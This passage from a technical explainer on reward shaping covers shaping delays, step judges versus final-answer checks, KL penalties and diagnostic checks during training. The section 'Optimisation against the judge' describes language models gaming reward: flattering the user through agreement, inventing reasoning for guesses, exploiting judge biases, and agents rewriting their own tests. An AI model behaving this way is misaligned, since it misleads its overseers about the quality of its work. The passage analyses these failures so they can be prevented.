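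The potential can still delay discovery of the gap. Picking up the key earns 0.27 immediately and walking towards the gap earns nothing, so the agent will probably learn the door route first. Its estimate for that route approaches 0.59, while its estimates for the untried moves stay at zero. Suppose the agent chooses one of five actions at random on 10% of its moves, and the gap requires three moves in a row that it doesn't currently prefer. It makes those three moves about once in 50³ = 125,000 attempts. An agent that always acted at random would make them about once in 5³ = 125 attempts.

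Rewarding the mountain car for moving towards the goal caused a measured delay of this kind. Bahrpeyma also cites a 2023 study by Gupta and colleagues, which found that potential-based shaping substantially impaired performance in some settings.

One repair is to learn how much weight to give the shaping reward F. The agent trains on R + wF, and an outer procedure adjusts the weight w to raise the task reward R alone. In the example with the one-time bonus, lowering w to 0.5 reduces the bonus to 0.15, just small enough for the agent to prefer the gap. In experiments by Hu and colleagues (2020), methods of this kind used helpful shaping and learned to ignore harmful shaping.

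The outer procedure adds computation because it has to estimate how changing w affects the trained policy. Differences between random seeds can hide that effect. The procedure also depends on exploration, because if the agent never goes through the gap, the task reward provides no evidence of a better route. Fading the advice, as PIES does, takes less computation but also removes good advice.

### Optimisation against the judge

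A language model can produce an enormous variety of outputs, so a judge that scores them accurately in tests may still be wrong about the outputs that training favours. The same can happen with a robot's progress model.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describes several targets of reward hacking. A model may exaggerate surface features that judges tend to like, such as length, polite wording and agreement with the user. It may guess an answer and invent reasoning to support it, or exploit a particular judge's biases. An agent with access to files and tools may rewrite the tests that determine its reward.

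Step rewards could reduce some of this hacking. Checking only the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound derivation, whereas a judge that examines the steps can reject the guess. *ContextRL* (2026) fine-tuned models that process images and text on 50,000 answers, varying the share with correct results but flawed reasoning from 0% to 30%. As the share rose, performance fell on most benchmarks, especially reasoning tests. The models imitated these answers rather than learning from rewards, so the experiment supports checking steps only indirectly.

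The opposing argument is that a learned step judge has its own weaknesses, and a long solution gives the model many chances to exploit them. The 2025 PURE experiments support both sides, because models exploited both the final-answer checker and the summed step scores. Combining minimum step scores with final-answer rewards gave the best results.

A step judge's mistakes are easier to exploit when the judge can add reward than when it can only withhold it. Suppose it wrongly accepts each flawed step 5% of the time, independently. If an answer earns its final reward only when every step passes, an answer with three flawed steps passes with probability 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, and a wrong final answer earns nothing. If each accepted step earns 1 instead, three flawed steps earn 0.15 on average and thirty earn 1.5, even when the final answer is wrong. In practice, the error rate will rise in both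 cases as the model learns what the judge accepts.

Withholding intermediate rewards from failed attempts is safer, but it gives up their main benefit, which is credit for partial progress. Point matching and TRACE do credit failed attempts, but they tie the credit to a known solution or answer, which leaves the judge less to decide. They can't be used when no such reference exists. The evidence therefore supports adding step checks to a reliable final check, but not replacing the final check with learned step scores.

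Developers can also limit how far training moves the model. Wang and colleagues give the usual objective, which is to maximise the average of

judge's score − β × (divergence from the original model)

The best policy for this objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the original model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a trick that scores 2 points more than every other answer. At β = 1, that chance rises to about 7 in a million. At β = 0.1, the trick becomes 485 times as likely as all other answers combined. A large β protects against rare tricks, but it equally holds back correct solutions that were just as rare.

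Another option is to retrain the judge on newly discovered tricks. This changes the reward during training, with the problems described above, and Wang and colleagues warn that the model and the judge may come to share blind spots. Improving the judge doesn't help if an agent can edit the tests or the record of its score, so both must be kept out of its reach, as they are for the reward-writing agent in ARBO.

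### Checks during training

The most useful check is to plot task success separately from the total training reward. If the total keeps rising while success stalls or falls, the agent is probably exploiting the extra reward. This happened in the PRM4RL experiments when the agent was rewarded for progress itself. Where the extra reward replaces the task reward, Bahrpeyma recommends an independent measure, such as human ratings of outputs not used in training.

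The judge also needs to be checked on the steps it rewarded. In the example at the start of this section, a person would find about two errors in 100 random steps but about 96 in 100 rewarded steps. The sampled steps should come from the current policy, and the check should be repeated during training, because the judge's error rate can rise as the policy's behaviour changes.

Potential-based shaping allows an exact test. For every complete episode, including those that run out of time, the discounted shaping rewards should sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state. Any other total points to a bug, such as a missing discount factor, a mismatched version of the potential, or a final state whose potential is not zero. A loop that returns to the same state s after k steps should add up to

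(γᵏ − 1)Φ(s)

if the potential has not changed in the meantime. This is never positive when potentials are zero or above. Other kinds of shaping reward have no correct total to compare with, but a positive sum over a loop that achieves nothing is a warning.

Some problems show up only when the practitioner trains further agents for comparison. Bahrpeyma proposes several such runs:

| Comparison run | Question it answers |
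|---|---|
| No shaping | Does the extra reward help at all? |
| Best available fixed potential | Does the reward need to change during training? |
| Reward updates switched off | Do the updates themselves help or do harm? |
| Deliberately misleading reward | How much damage would a bad judge do? |

As in any fair comparison, each run needs the same tuning effort and several random seeds.
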